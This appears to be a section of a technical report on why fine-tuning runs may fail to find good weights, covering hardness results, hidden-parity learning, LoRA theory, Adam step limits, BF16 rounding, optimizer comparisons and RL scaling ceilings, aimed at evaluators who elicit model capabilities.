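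Knowing that good weights exist wouldn't help in the worst case. If some method quickly found good weights whenever they existed, anyone could quickly determine whether they exist by running it for its allotted time and checking the result. The problem is still hard when some error is allowed. Abrahamsen and colleagues proved in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that deciding whether any weights bring the total error below a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect that to be harder than any NP-complete problem.

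These theorems concern whether weights can fit a training set, not how well they do on new inputs. They show that every efficient method almost certainly fails on some training sets, but not how common such sets are. Blum and Rivest add that data that is hard to fit with one network may be easy to fit with another. Training one variant of their network is NP-complete, but a single node that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any data that the variant can fit, and its weights can be found in polynomial time.

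The theorems don't favor prompts either, since both searches are NP-complete. Gradient descent can fail on a task even when the task has a very short description, so a task that some prompt solves can still be a worst case.

### A hidden parity defeats ordinary training

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied such a task. Each input is a string of d bits, and the right answer depends on a randomly chosen subset of the positions, which the network isn't told. The answer is the parity of the subset, defined as +1 if the number of 1s at those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. Their network had one hidden layer of 10d units, enough to compute the parity of any subset with the right weights. They trained it on random strings with their right answers. As d grew, the network learned less in a fixed number of steps, and around d = 30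 it did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

Gradient descent has trouble partly because a nearly correct subset scores no better than an entirely wrong one. If the hidden positions are 3, 7 and 12, and the network computes the parity of positions 3, 7 and 13, its answer is wrong whenever bits 12 and 13 differ. That happens half the time, so the network scores 50%.

The effect on the gradient can be worked out. Let h be the right answer, p the network's output and ½(p − h)² the loss. Averaged over all inputs, which E denotes, the gradient is

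E[p∇p] − E[h∇p]

where ∇p is the list of rates at which the output changes with each weight. Only the second term depends on the hidden subset, and it measures how strongly the right answers correlate with those rates. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated with each other, and no function can correlate strongly with very many mutually uncorrelated ones. If G² is the average squared length of ∇p, the squared length of the second term, summed over every possible subset, is at most G². There are 2ᵈ subsets, so

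variance of the gradient across subsets ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

Thirty bits have 2³⁰ subsets, about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset has a typical size of at most about G/33,000. A gradient estimated from n random examples has noise of roughly G/√n, so the batch would need around a billion examples before that part stood out from the noise.

The bound holds for any architecture, so a wider or deeper network wouldn't help. Training takes place on something like a plateau, where the gradient may not be small but barely depends on the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not attribute the failure to local minima or saddle points.

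Suppose we give a language model a prompt that lists the hidden positions, and ask whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. A model that can count reliably will answer correctly, perhaps after writing out the bits. The prompt provides the 30 yes-or-no facts that the gradient barely reflects. If the prompt scores 100% and a training run on answers alone stays at 50%, the findability inequality fails, even though suitable weights exist.

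But whoever wrote that prompt already knew the hidden positions. Someone guessing at instructions would do no better than gradient descent, because nearly every wrong subset scores 50%, so a wrong guess doesn't help them choose the next one. The search would take about half a billion guesses on average.

A different prompt, containing forty labeled random strings, could in principle work without anyone knowing the subset, if the model can run code. Each labeled string gives one equation in 30 unknowns, and forty random strings almost always determine the solution. The model could then find it quickly with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations. Ordinary training has the same information in its data, but it averages the gradients from separate examples instead of combining the examples with one another as elimination does. In terms of the three brackets, parity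 is therefore a failure of the optimizer more than of the data.

The variance bound doesn't prove that gradient descent can never learn parity. The formal impossibility results assume that each gradient has a small error, which may be the least helpful one possible. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. The bound also permits a much stronger signal if the hidden subset has only three positions out of 30, because there are only 4,060 such subsets. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random batches, learns parities with close to the least computation possible.

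### Training on the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if the training data includes the right intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, arranged the hidden bits in a tree. The parity of eight bits, for instance, comes from the parities of four pairs, which are combined into two results and then one. Their one-layer transformer produces these results one at a time, and the loss counts errors in all of them. During training, the model receives the correct earlier results at every step, a method called teacher forcing. They proved that with somewhat more than d² examples, the model can answer accurately on new strings after a single gradient step.

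Gradient descent works here because each intermediate result depends on only two earlier ones. There are 2,016 ways to choose two positions out of 64, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32. In the gradient for one intermediate result, the right pair contributes a term that grows in proportion to the number of examples n, while a wrong pair's term typically grows only about as fast as √n.

Kim and Suzuki also ran experiments with 64-bit strings, up to 32 hidden bits and 100,000 examples. A model trained only on final answers stopped improving almost at once and never beat chance. With teacher forcing, the model solved the task. A model trained on the intermediate results without teacher forcing got better at predicting them, but it still failed on the final answer with 32 hidden bits because early mistakes caused errors in later steps. Kim and Suzuki fixed this by adding a filter that blanked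 out later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

Their transformer was built for the task, with a fixed function for combining two bits, so it only had to learn which positions to combine. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar advantage with ordinary image networks. Each input was a group of pictures of sloping lines, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. With larger groups, a network trained only on that answer made no progress in 20,000 steps, while one also trained on the slope of each line learned the task in 2,500.

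Writing out the intermediate parities requires knowing the hidden bits. These results are therefore encouraging for tasks where people can demonstrate the steps, but they give no reason to expect training on final answers alone to find a method nobody has written down.

### Wide networks and the kernel view

The strongest general reason for optimism about training comes from very wide networks. If the weights θ move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output on an input x is approximately

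f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is linear in the weights, so the squared loss is convex and has no bad local minima. The change in one output caused by a training step on another input x′ then depends on a fixed quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

For an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights, this kernel doesn't change during training, and gradient descent with small steps reaches the lowest training loss.

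That guarantee does not extend to new inputs. On 30-bit parity, a wide enough network could reach zero training loss by memorizing the examples and still do no better than chance on strings it hadn't seen.

A pretrained model has finite width, and its weights are not random. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to pretrained starting points. The extended theory applies when the linear approximation is good and the gradients ∇f stay about the same throughout the run. They proved that fine-tuning can meet both conditions as the network's width grows if the task is "natural", meaning that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve it perfectly with a suitable prompt.

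They tested the theory on 14 language tasks with models that fill in missing words. To judge whether a review is favorable, for example, they could add "It was" after the review and have the model choose between "great" and "terrible" for the next word. With such a prompt, the kernel's predictions on new inputs were often good, and the kernel often described the course of fine-tuning, but it did badly when there was no meaningful prompt.

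The theory explains why fine-tuning succeeds on a task when the training setup already includes a good prompt. If nobody has found such a prompt, the theory's main assumption may not hold for the evaluator's training run, so it may not be possible to use the theory to bound how well unknown prompts could perform.

### LoRA converges or "fails loudly"

Kim, Kim and Ryu proved a result about LoRA that doesn't rely on the linear approximation. The rank of a weight change is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and LoRA limits the rank to a chosen value r. Their theorem assumes the following.

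- Among all possible weight changes, the best one has rank r or less. "Best" means lowest training loss plus a penalty on large changes, which weight decay supplies.
- Within some distance of the best change, the downhill direction from any low-rank change points partly toward the best one. A number α, which has to be positive, measures how strongly.
- Within the same distance, the slope doesn't change too abruptly. A number β measures how fast it can change.

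The theorem concerns points in that region where the slope is zero and no direction curves downward, which is where we can expect gradient descent to stop. If 2α is greater than β, every such point is a global minimum. Otherwise, each is either a global minimum or a bad solution that uses the full rank r and lies far from the best weight change. Kim and colleagues call the second outcome "failing loudly" because anyone who checks the size and rank of the weight change can notice it. They argue that it is unlikely in practice because LoRA starts with no weight change and weight decay favors small, low-rank changes.

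In an experiment on judging the sentiment of film reviews, a run did fail this way, but only when it started from large random values. The resulting weight change was large and high-rank, and it gave poor accuracy on new reviews. Runs that started from smaller values did not get stuck.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about α. Kim and colleagues estimated α and β from 1,000 random samples for a small language model. At rank 8, β was about 8 times α, and at rank 32 it was about 321 times α. At rank 64 the estimate of α was negative, so the theorem no longer applied. Because α is a worst case over all low-rank changes in the region, random sampling can overestimate it but not underestimate it. In the parity task, the gradient hardly depends on which weights are right, so it can't reliably point toward them.

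The theorem also covers only training loss. A run can reach the global minimum with a small, low-rank weight change and still do worse on new inputs than a prompt would. Checking the size and rank of the change would not reveal this failure.

Other theorems have weaker assumptions and weaker guarantees. Mu and Klabjan require only that the original loss have a lower limit and a slope that doesn't change too abruptly. With learning rates set by their formula, the smallest squared gradient found in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/log T. After a thousand steps, halving that bound would require continuing to a million. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) improves the bound to a polynomial rate. But the gradient can also be near zero at a saddle point, on a plateau or at a bad local minimum, so neither result guarantees a low loss.

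*Convergent Stochastic Training of Multi-Headed Attention and Understanding LoRA* (Sun, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence to the global minimum with no assumptions about the data or the model's width. The proof covers a single attention layer and a two-layer network trained with LoRA. It uses an idealized, continuous version of gradient descent with added noise, and the loss is the squared training error plus a penalty on large weights. The bound on the time needed to get within ε of the minimum includes a factor of e^(1/ε), which is about 22,000 when ε is 0.1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ when ε is 0.01. Noise will eventually carry training past any barrier in the loss, but this proof doesn't show that it will do so within a realistic training time.

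### The surroundings of a pretrained model

Because the theorems depend so much on the starting point, the shape of the loss near pretrained weights matters. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models and tested the results on various tasks. They defined the density of solutions as the probability that such a change raises the score by at least a given margin. Density rose steadily with model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Good settings were so rare around small models that finding them took a method like gradient descent, but common enough around large models to find by random guessing.

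Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that tries thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 resulting models and combines their answers by vote. With equal training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on new test questions. Much of the gain came from voting, which also improved the standard methods. But they could also train a single model to imitate the group, which raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the group's 76.4%.

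Much of the gain came from questions the model had already solved but answered in the wrong format. When a 3-billion-parameter model went through the same process on GSM8K, these made up 19.0% of the test questions, and questions it had previously got wrong but now solved made up another 12.3%. Gains also leveled off as the number of guesses grew, and Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require searching outside the neighborhood, where good settings could again be rare.

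*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the same neighborhood as flatter. Benchmark scores stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance along a random direction, then collapsed. This flat basin was wider in larger models. Along the worst direction, found by optimization, scores collapsed almost immediately. Both descriptions can be true if most directions change scores little and a search through thousands finds the useful exceptions. The basins also show why training uses the probability of the right answer, which varies smoothly, instead of a right-or-wrong score, which is flat across the basin and provides no slope.

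Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer more direct evidence that fine-tuning is easy when the model already has the skill. They trained only one vector per layer, and the model adds that same vector to its internal state for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy on evaluation questions from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. They also trained the vectors from several random seeds for each of nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language. Mixtures of two trained solutions, including the halfway point, typically kept about 99% of the gain, so the runs had landed in one connected region rather than in separate valleys like those in the one-weight example.

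Those regions varied in width. Random guessing found improvements on GSM8K in 12 of the 18 models, but for the three behaviors with the narrowest regions it found none in any model. The model also needed to have the skill before this training began. Gröger and colleagues repeated the training on earlier versions of one model, saved partway through pretraining. On several kinds of question, versions pretrained on fewer than about 105 billion tokens still did no better after the training than always giving the most common answer.

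This is good evidence that local minima are not the main danger when fine-tuning elicits a familiar skill. It is weaker evidence about what training misses, because Gröger and colleagues mapped the regions around solutions training had found, so they would have missed a better setting in a narrow region far from those solutions. They also found that examples in a prompt shift the model's internal state in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one LoRA learns, so the solutions training finds need not be near the ones that would reproduce a good prompt.

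## How do the learning rate, the number of steps and the optimizer limit a run?

A run can miss a good weight setting even when no bad minimum, saddle point or plateau is in its way. The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the weights can move. Rounding can cancel small movements, and large ones can damage abilities the task depends on. Trying several training settings fixes many of these failures, but some differences between optimizers and between training methods remain after careful tuning.

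### A bowl that takes thousands of steps

Suppose a model has two weights, and let u and v be their distances from the best values. The loss is

L = ½(u² + 0.001v²)

This is a bowl with its lowest point at u = v = 0. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u by 1 − η and v by 1 − 0.001η.

The steep direction limits the learning rate. Gradient descent is stable here only at rates below 2. At a rate of 2.1, each step multiplies u by −1.1, so the run diverges. At a rate of 1, one step removes the error in u but only 0.1% of the error in v. After 1,000 steps at that rate, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the error in v is left. Even at a rate of 1.9, 15% of it is left after 1,000 steps.

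Someone watching the loss would probably stop much earlier. If u and v both start at 1, the first step lowers the loss from 0.5005 to about 0.0005, and the curve then looks flat. The remaining error may still matter, since a direction can have a shallow slope because only one training example in a thousand depends on it. A test made up of such examples would show that the model had barely begun to learn them.

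Momentum carries part of each earlier step into the next. In this example, adding it with well-chosen settings brings both errors below 1% within 200 steps. But real losses have far more directions, and nobody knows in advance how shallow the important ones are.

### How far Adam can move a weight

Most fine-tuning uses an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight separately. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for every weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and s, the average of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, the update is

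change in weight = −η × m / √s

If the gradient stays the same from step to step, m equals the gradient and √s equals its size, so m/√s is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by η. Making every gradient a hundred times larger doesn't change the step. If the gradient keeps switching sign, m is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. The learning rate therefore roughly caps the size of each step.

A step can exceed the cap. Kingma and Ba put the largest step at about 3.2η with their default settings, for a weight whose gradient has been zero until that step. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) built a sequence of gradients that reaches 6.57η and proved a limit of 10η. Their sequence needs 100,000 nearly zero gradients followed by a run of large ones, which is unlikely in practice. With the settings that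 many developers of large models use, the proven limit is about 1.4η.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 1,000 steps move a weight by about 0.01 at most. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the weights of five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and found median sizes from about 0.010 to 0.018. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a median weight could at most double or fall to zero in those 1,000 steps. It would normally move much less, because gradients from different batches push it in different directions. If the direction of each step were random, it would typically move about 0.0003.

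Reinforcement learning usually has a tighter limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, 1,000 steps could move a weight by about 0.0005, and the paper's longest run, of 7,400 steps, by only about 0.004.

A token patch, the weight change that reproduces a prompt's effect at one token, gives a rough idea of how far the weights need to move. Suppose the patched matrix has 1,000 columns and entries that behave like random numbers, and the prompt changes the attention output by a vector as long as the output itself. The patch then changes the matrix by about 3% of its size, or roughly 0.0003 for a weight of 0.01. Adam needs at least 30 steps to cover that distance at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and at least 600 at 5 × 10⁻⁷. By this rough estimate, distance seldom limits supervised fine-tuning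 (training on example answers), but it could limit a short reinforcement learning run.

Small movements in the weights can still have large effects. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared publicly released models with their earlier versions. Supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights by about 15% of their total size, and reinforcement learning by about 0.1%. Each change affected the model's next-token probabilities more than a random change of the same size would, by a factor of about 5 for supervised fine-tuning and between about 400 and 1,500 for reinforcement learning. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor measure of what a run has learned, but it matters when a good setting of the weights lies further away than the run can go.

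### Decay schedules

Most runs raise the learning rate during a short warmup and then lower it, often to zero. Adam can move a weight by at most roughly the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. If the rate falls linearly from 10⁻⁵ to zero over 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.005, half of what a constant rate of 10⁻⁵ would allow.

Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so at a constant learning rate the weights keep jittering and never settle. In Shiromani's simplified model of SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the variance of this jitter is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A run can therefore start with a high rate to move the weights further, then lower it to let them settle.

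The drawback of a decaying learning rate is that it makes any loss curve level off, whether or not the weights are near a good setting. In the two-weight example, a rate that falls steadily from 1 to zero over 1,000 steps leaves about 61% of the error in v. Further training does nothing unless someone raises the rate again.

### Updates that round to nothing

Computers store weights with limited precision. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006. If Adam adds 0.00001 to a BF16 weight of 0.01, the result rounds back to the old value. After 1,000 such steps, the weight is still 0.01 when it should have doubled to 0.02.

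The standard remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format. Small updates accumulate in the master copy, and the model computes with a rounded version of it. In the example, the rounded weight then changes about once every six steps.

Some training setups leave out the master copy, which Shiromani describes as a common default. Without it, in Shiromani's experiments on a half-billion-parameter model, 99% of the weights could never move at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 90% at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and between 36% and 46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the two lower rates, the same training with a master copy moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far. An evaluator who left out the master copy could train for a long time and wrongly conclude that the model had little to learn.

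Keeping a master copy reduces the effect of rounding but doesn't remove it. Miahi and Belilovsky found that a typical reinforcement learning step leaves about 99% of the BF16 weights unchanged. The updates still take effect, but late. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that at learning rates around 10⁻⁶, models in BF16 need more training to reach a given reward than models in FP16, a 16-bit format with smaller gaps between values. Switching to FP16 reduces the problem. So does stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the unrounded value.

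Raising the learning rate also helps make up for updates that rounding suppresses. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), runs that update BF16 weights directly therefore need higher rates than runs with FP32 weights.

A run can succeed even if it leaves many weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared models before and after training and found that supervised fine-tuning typically left between 0.6% and 18.8% of BF16 weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92%. Many of those reinforcement learning runs produced well-known reasoning models.

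### What a high learning rate damages

Low learning rates limit how far the weights move, but raising the rate soon makes reinforcement learning unstable. Miahi and Belilovsky used GRPO, a method in which the model answers each question several times and training reinforces the answers that beat the group's average. Their runs became unstable at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

A high learning rate can also do harm in a run that looks successful. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) carried out about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 to 600 million parameters. After each run, they measured the loss on new examples of the fine-tuning data and on the kind of text used in pretraining. At higher rates, the models learned more from the fine-tuning data but forgot more of what they had learned in pretraining. A hard task may need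 both kinds of knowledge. For example, a model trained on hacking exercises still has to read documentation and write working code, and the rate that best fits the exercises may damage those skills.

Some forgetting comes from the training objective, not the learning rate. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analyzed a simplified attention model that predicts a number from several inputs. After pretraining, the model could learn a new rule from examples in its prompt. Lee and colleagues then worked out the optimal weights for one particular rule with no examples in the prompt. If training can change all the attention weights, the optimal model predicts perfectly (apart from noise) without examples. But when it gets examples, even an unlimited number, its error is as large as if it always answered zero.

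If training changes only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, the model keeps most of both abilities. With 16 inputs, 10% of the avoidable error remains without examples and 0.25% with many examples. These results come from a much simpler model than any in use, but they show damage that better optimization would not remove, because it occurs at the optimum. This matters to an evaluator who plans to fine-tune a model and then look for good prompts for it.

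### SGD, Adam, Muon and evolution strategies

SGD takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it moves slowly in shallow directions. Adam largely corrects for this when the shallow directions line up with individual weights. A simplified version of Adam moves every weight by exactly the learning rate η, against the sign of its gradient. With η = 0.001, it brings both u and v in the two-weight example from 1 to about zero in 1,000 steps, although the gradient for v starts a thousand times smaller than the gradient for u. If the steep and shallow directions both ran diagonally across the two weights, rescaling each weight separately would help much less.

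Kingma and Ba's experiments show the same pattern. Adam trained much faster than SGD with momentum on film reviews represented by which of 10,000 words they contain. Most of those words are rare, so their weights seldom receive a gradient. On images of handwritten digits, the two optimizers did about equally well.

Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole instead of weight by weight. Any such update is a sum of simple parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength, and Muon makes these strengths nearly equal. In pretraining, it needs about half as much computation as Adam, and developers have used it for models with up to a trillion parameters.

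Muon has done less well at fine-tuning models pretrained with Adam, as most open models were. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B with both optimizers, searching for the best learning rate for each and averaging over three random seeds.

| Test | Adam, all weights | Muon, all weights | Adam, LoRA | Muon, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 61.7% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
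| Programming (HumanEval) | 35.6% | 34.4% | 27.9% | 29.5% |
| Common sense | 67.5% | 67.6% | 67.4% | 67.4% |

Muon's four-point deficit in math remained after the search over learning rates. Qu and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers. To test this, they pretrained two versions of a 561-million-parameter model, one with each optimizer. Each version fine-tuned better with the optimizer used to pretrain it. With the other optimizer, the best result was worse and came at a lower learning rate, which suggests that mismatched updates disrupt what the model learned in pretraining. LoRA, which restricts the updates, narrowed the gap.

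The evidence for the mismatch is stronger for models pretrained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Li and colleagues also found that AdamW consistently beat Muon at fine-tuning these models, but neither optimizer was consistently better on models pretrained with Muon.

They also found that the pretraining optimizer affects how well a model can be fine-tuned. Given enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW had a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting than models pretrained with Muon, even though the Muon models had a lower pretraining loss. AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens of pretraining data per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, and at only 10 tokens per parameter for models with 600 million. An evaluator can change the fine-tuning optimizer but not how the model was pretrained.

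Evolution strategies don't use gradients at all. They add random noise to all the weights many times over, score each resulting model, and move toward the noise that scored well:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (Zᵢ × εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the i-th set of random numbers, Zᵢ is the i-th model's score in standard deviations above or below the average, and α is the learning rate. The method needs only a score for each model, so it works even when the score can't be differentiated.

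*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports good results with only 30 noisy copies of the model per step, even though a few dozen random directions cover almost none of the possible changes to billions of weights. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies produced significantly better models than reinforcement learning. They improved every model tested, including some on which reinforcement learning had failed. This fits Gan and Isola's finding that useful weight changes are common around large pretrained models.

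*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO and finds that they reach similar accuracy by very different weight changes. Shiromani cites its finding that GRPO moved the weights about a hundredth as far as evolution strategies did. The models on which only evolution strategies worked are a more direct warning for evaluators, because a failed reinforcement learning run on them would have been weak evidence of what training could achieve.

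### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, but an evaluator who uses LoRA needs to know whether it lowers the score.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each setting. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. This required adding LoRA to all layers, particularly the MLPs. Adding it only to attention gave worse results, even with a similar number of trainable weights.

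LoRA learned more slowly than full fine-tuning when the dataset held more information than the added weights could store, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. A higher rank didn't fix this, so the cause is probably that LoRA learns a product of two matrices, which is harder to optimize than a single matrix.

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information rewards convey. If each attempt yields one bit, a run with 10,000 math problems and 32 attempts at each gives at most about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA on the model in question has 3 million trainable weights. A 30-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contains at most about 500 bits, so the run could in principle receive far more information than a good prompt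 contains. But the rewards may not be informative about the behavior that the prompt would produce.

LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. In tests on 14 models, its best rate was about 9.8 times as high, and preliminary evidence suggested a factor of 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. LoRA starts with one of its two matrices at zero, so changes to the other have almost no effect at first, and a short run has less time to get past this slow start. Thinking Machines has no full explanation for the roughly tenfold difference. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for predicting how the best rate changes with rank, so that people don't have to search for it again each time they change the rank.

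According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people who switch to LoRA often keep their full fine-tuning learning rate, which is about ten times too low for LoRA. Early in training, 1,000 steps at that rate move the weights about as far as 100 steps at the right one, so LoRA can look much weaker than it is.

A poorly chosen learning rate doesn't explain every difference. In the table above, full fine-tuning with Adam beat LoRA with Adam by almost eight points in programming, after a search over learning rates for both. Qu and colleagues used rank 8 and 100,000 training examples, so LoRA may have had too few weights for the data. Thinking Machines measured loss in its supervised experiments, while Qu and colleagues counted working programs. A small difference in loss can mean a larger difference in how many programs work.

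Models that score equally on the trained task can also differ in other ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. LoRA forgets less overall, and these directions cause most of the forgetting that does occur. Scaling them down after training restored much of the model's fit to its pretraining data, with little loss on the new task. For an evaluator whose task relies on old skills as well as new ones, LoRA may be the better choice even when cost doesn't matter.

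### How much the random seed matters

Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds can end at different scores. The seed determines the order of the training examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of one of the matrices. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share that each model carried out. In the most extreme case, the share for a model with one billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds. Some of that spread probably comes from randomness in generating the answers.

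Qu and colleagues' results varied less in math, where the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.8 points, than in programming, where it reached 1.4 points for LoRA with Adam. Muon's 1.6-point advantage over Adam with LoRA in programming may therefore be due to chance.

An evaluator who wants the most a model can do should run several seeds and keep the best, but the gains are limited. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs averages about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, those are gains of 1.6 and 3.5 points. Bad luck with the seed is therefore unlikely to explain why a prompt beats the average run by 20 points.

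Extra seeds help more when some runs fail outright. If one seed in four ruins a run, three independent runs all fail 1.6% of the time. The evaluator should choose the best run on one set of questions and report its score on another. Otherwise, some of the apparent gain will come from lucky answers.

### Do longer runs reach the same ceiling?

If all sensible training methods eventually reached the same score, an evaluator could pick any of them and train for long enough. Khatri and colleagues tested this for reinforcement learning in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems and measured the share of new problems it solved as training went on. To each run they fitted a curve of the form

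score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 2, for example, the run has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

For stable training methods, the curves predicted later results well. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and got a ceiling of 0.645. After 100,000 GPU-hours, the score was leveling off near 0.65. Three independent runs of the same method gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

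Different methods had different ceilings, and numerical precision had a large effect. In these systems one program writes the rollouts and another does the training, and small rounding differences lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Computing the model's final scores in FP32 made the two agree more closely and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of loss function, bigger batches and longer answers also made a large difference.

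Other choices mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling. The effect of each choice also depended on the rest of the method. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices into a single method, ScaleRL, undoing any one of them, even the precision fix, made little difference to the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model.

The method that looks best early in a run may not be the best overall. Small batches and short answers looked better at first but fell behind later. Some methods never reached a plateau, including the one Khatri and colleagues started from, which became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

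The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula researchers fit. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same first part of their longest run, it predicted an eventual score of 1.0, which was clearly wrong. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a formula in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation and never levels off. Both fitted the observed part of the runs almost perfectly and predicted math scores reliably up to about twice the computation used for fitting, but did less well on coding and planning. Most runs end long before a plateau would appear, so their data can't show whether there is one.

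Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to one training method, one model, one set of problems and one maximum answer length. The change from 0.52 to 0.61 shows that better settings of the weights existed that the original method would never have reached. A prompt could also score above a method's ceiling, and training for longer with that method would not close the gap.

### What a hyperparameter sweep can repair

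A hyperparameter sweep repeats a run with different learning rates, batch sizes or other settings and keeps the run that scores best on held-out questions. It can fix a learning rate that is ten times too low for LoRA or so high that training diverges, and it can fix a run that is too short. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was too narrow. Disputes about failed fine-tuning, including the one over the chess runs, often depend on whether someone ran a proper sweep.

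Sweeps quickly require a lot of compute. Seven learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, two optimizers, two batch sizes and three seeds make 84 runs. If each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, as a typical large comparison run did for Khatri and colleagues, the sweep would take 1.3 million GPU-hours, more than three times the minimum they give for their whole study.

People therefore tend to sweep with short runs and use the winning settings for a long one. But the best settings can change with the length of the run. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026) derives a formula for the best learning rate for a family of optimizers whose steps have a fixed maximum length. With the batch size held constant, this rate is proportional to the training budget raised to the power −3/4, so a run 16 times as long needs one-eighth the rate. The formula comes from minimizing a theoretical bound, and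 real runs may not follow it exactly. Still, the formula and the early leads that later disappeared in Khatri and colleagues' runs are together a good reason to test a few settings at full length.

Other failures would persist however the learning rate and the number of steps were tuned. Muon's deficit in math persisted through such a sweep, and the forgetting in Lee and colleagues' model would too, unless the run stopped before reaching its optimum. The missing master copy is an intermediate case. A higher learning rate frees some of the frozen weights but also increases forgetting, while storing the weights in FP32 removes the problem without increasing forgetting.
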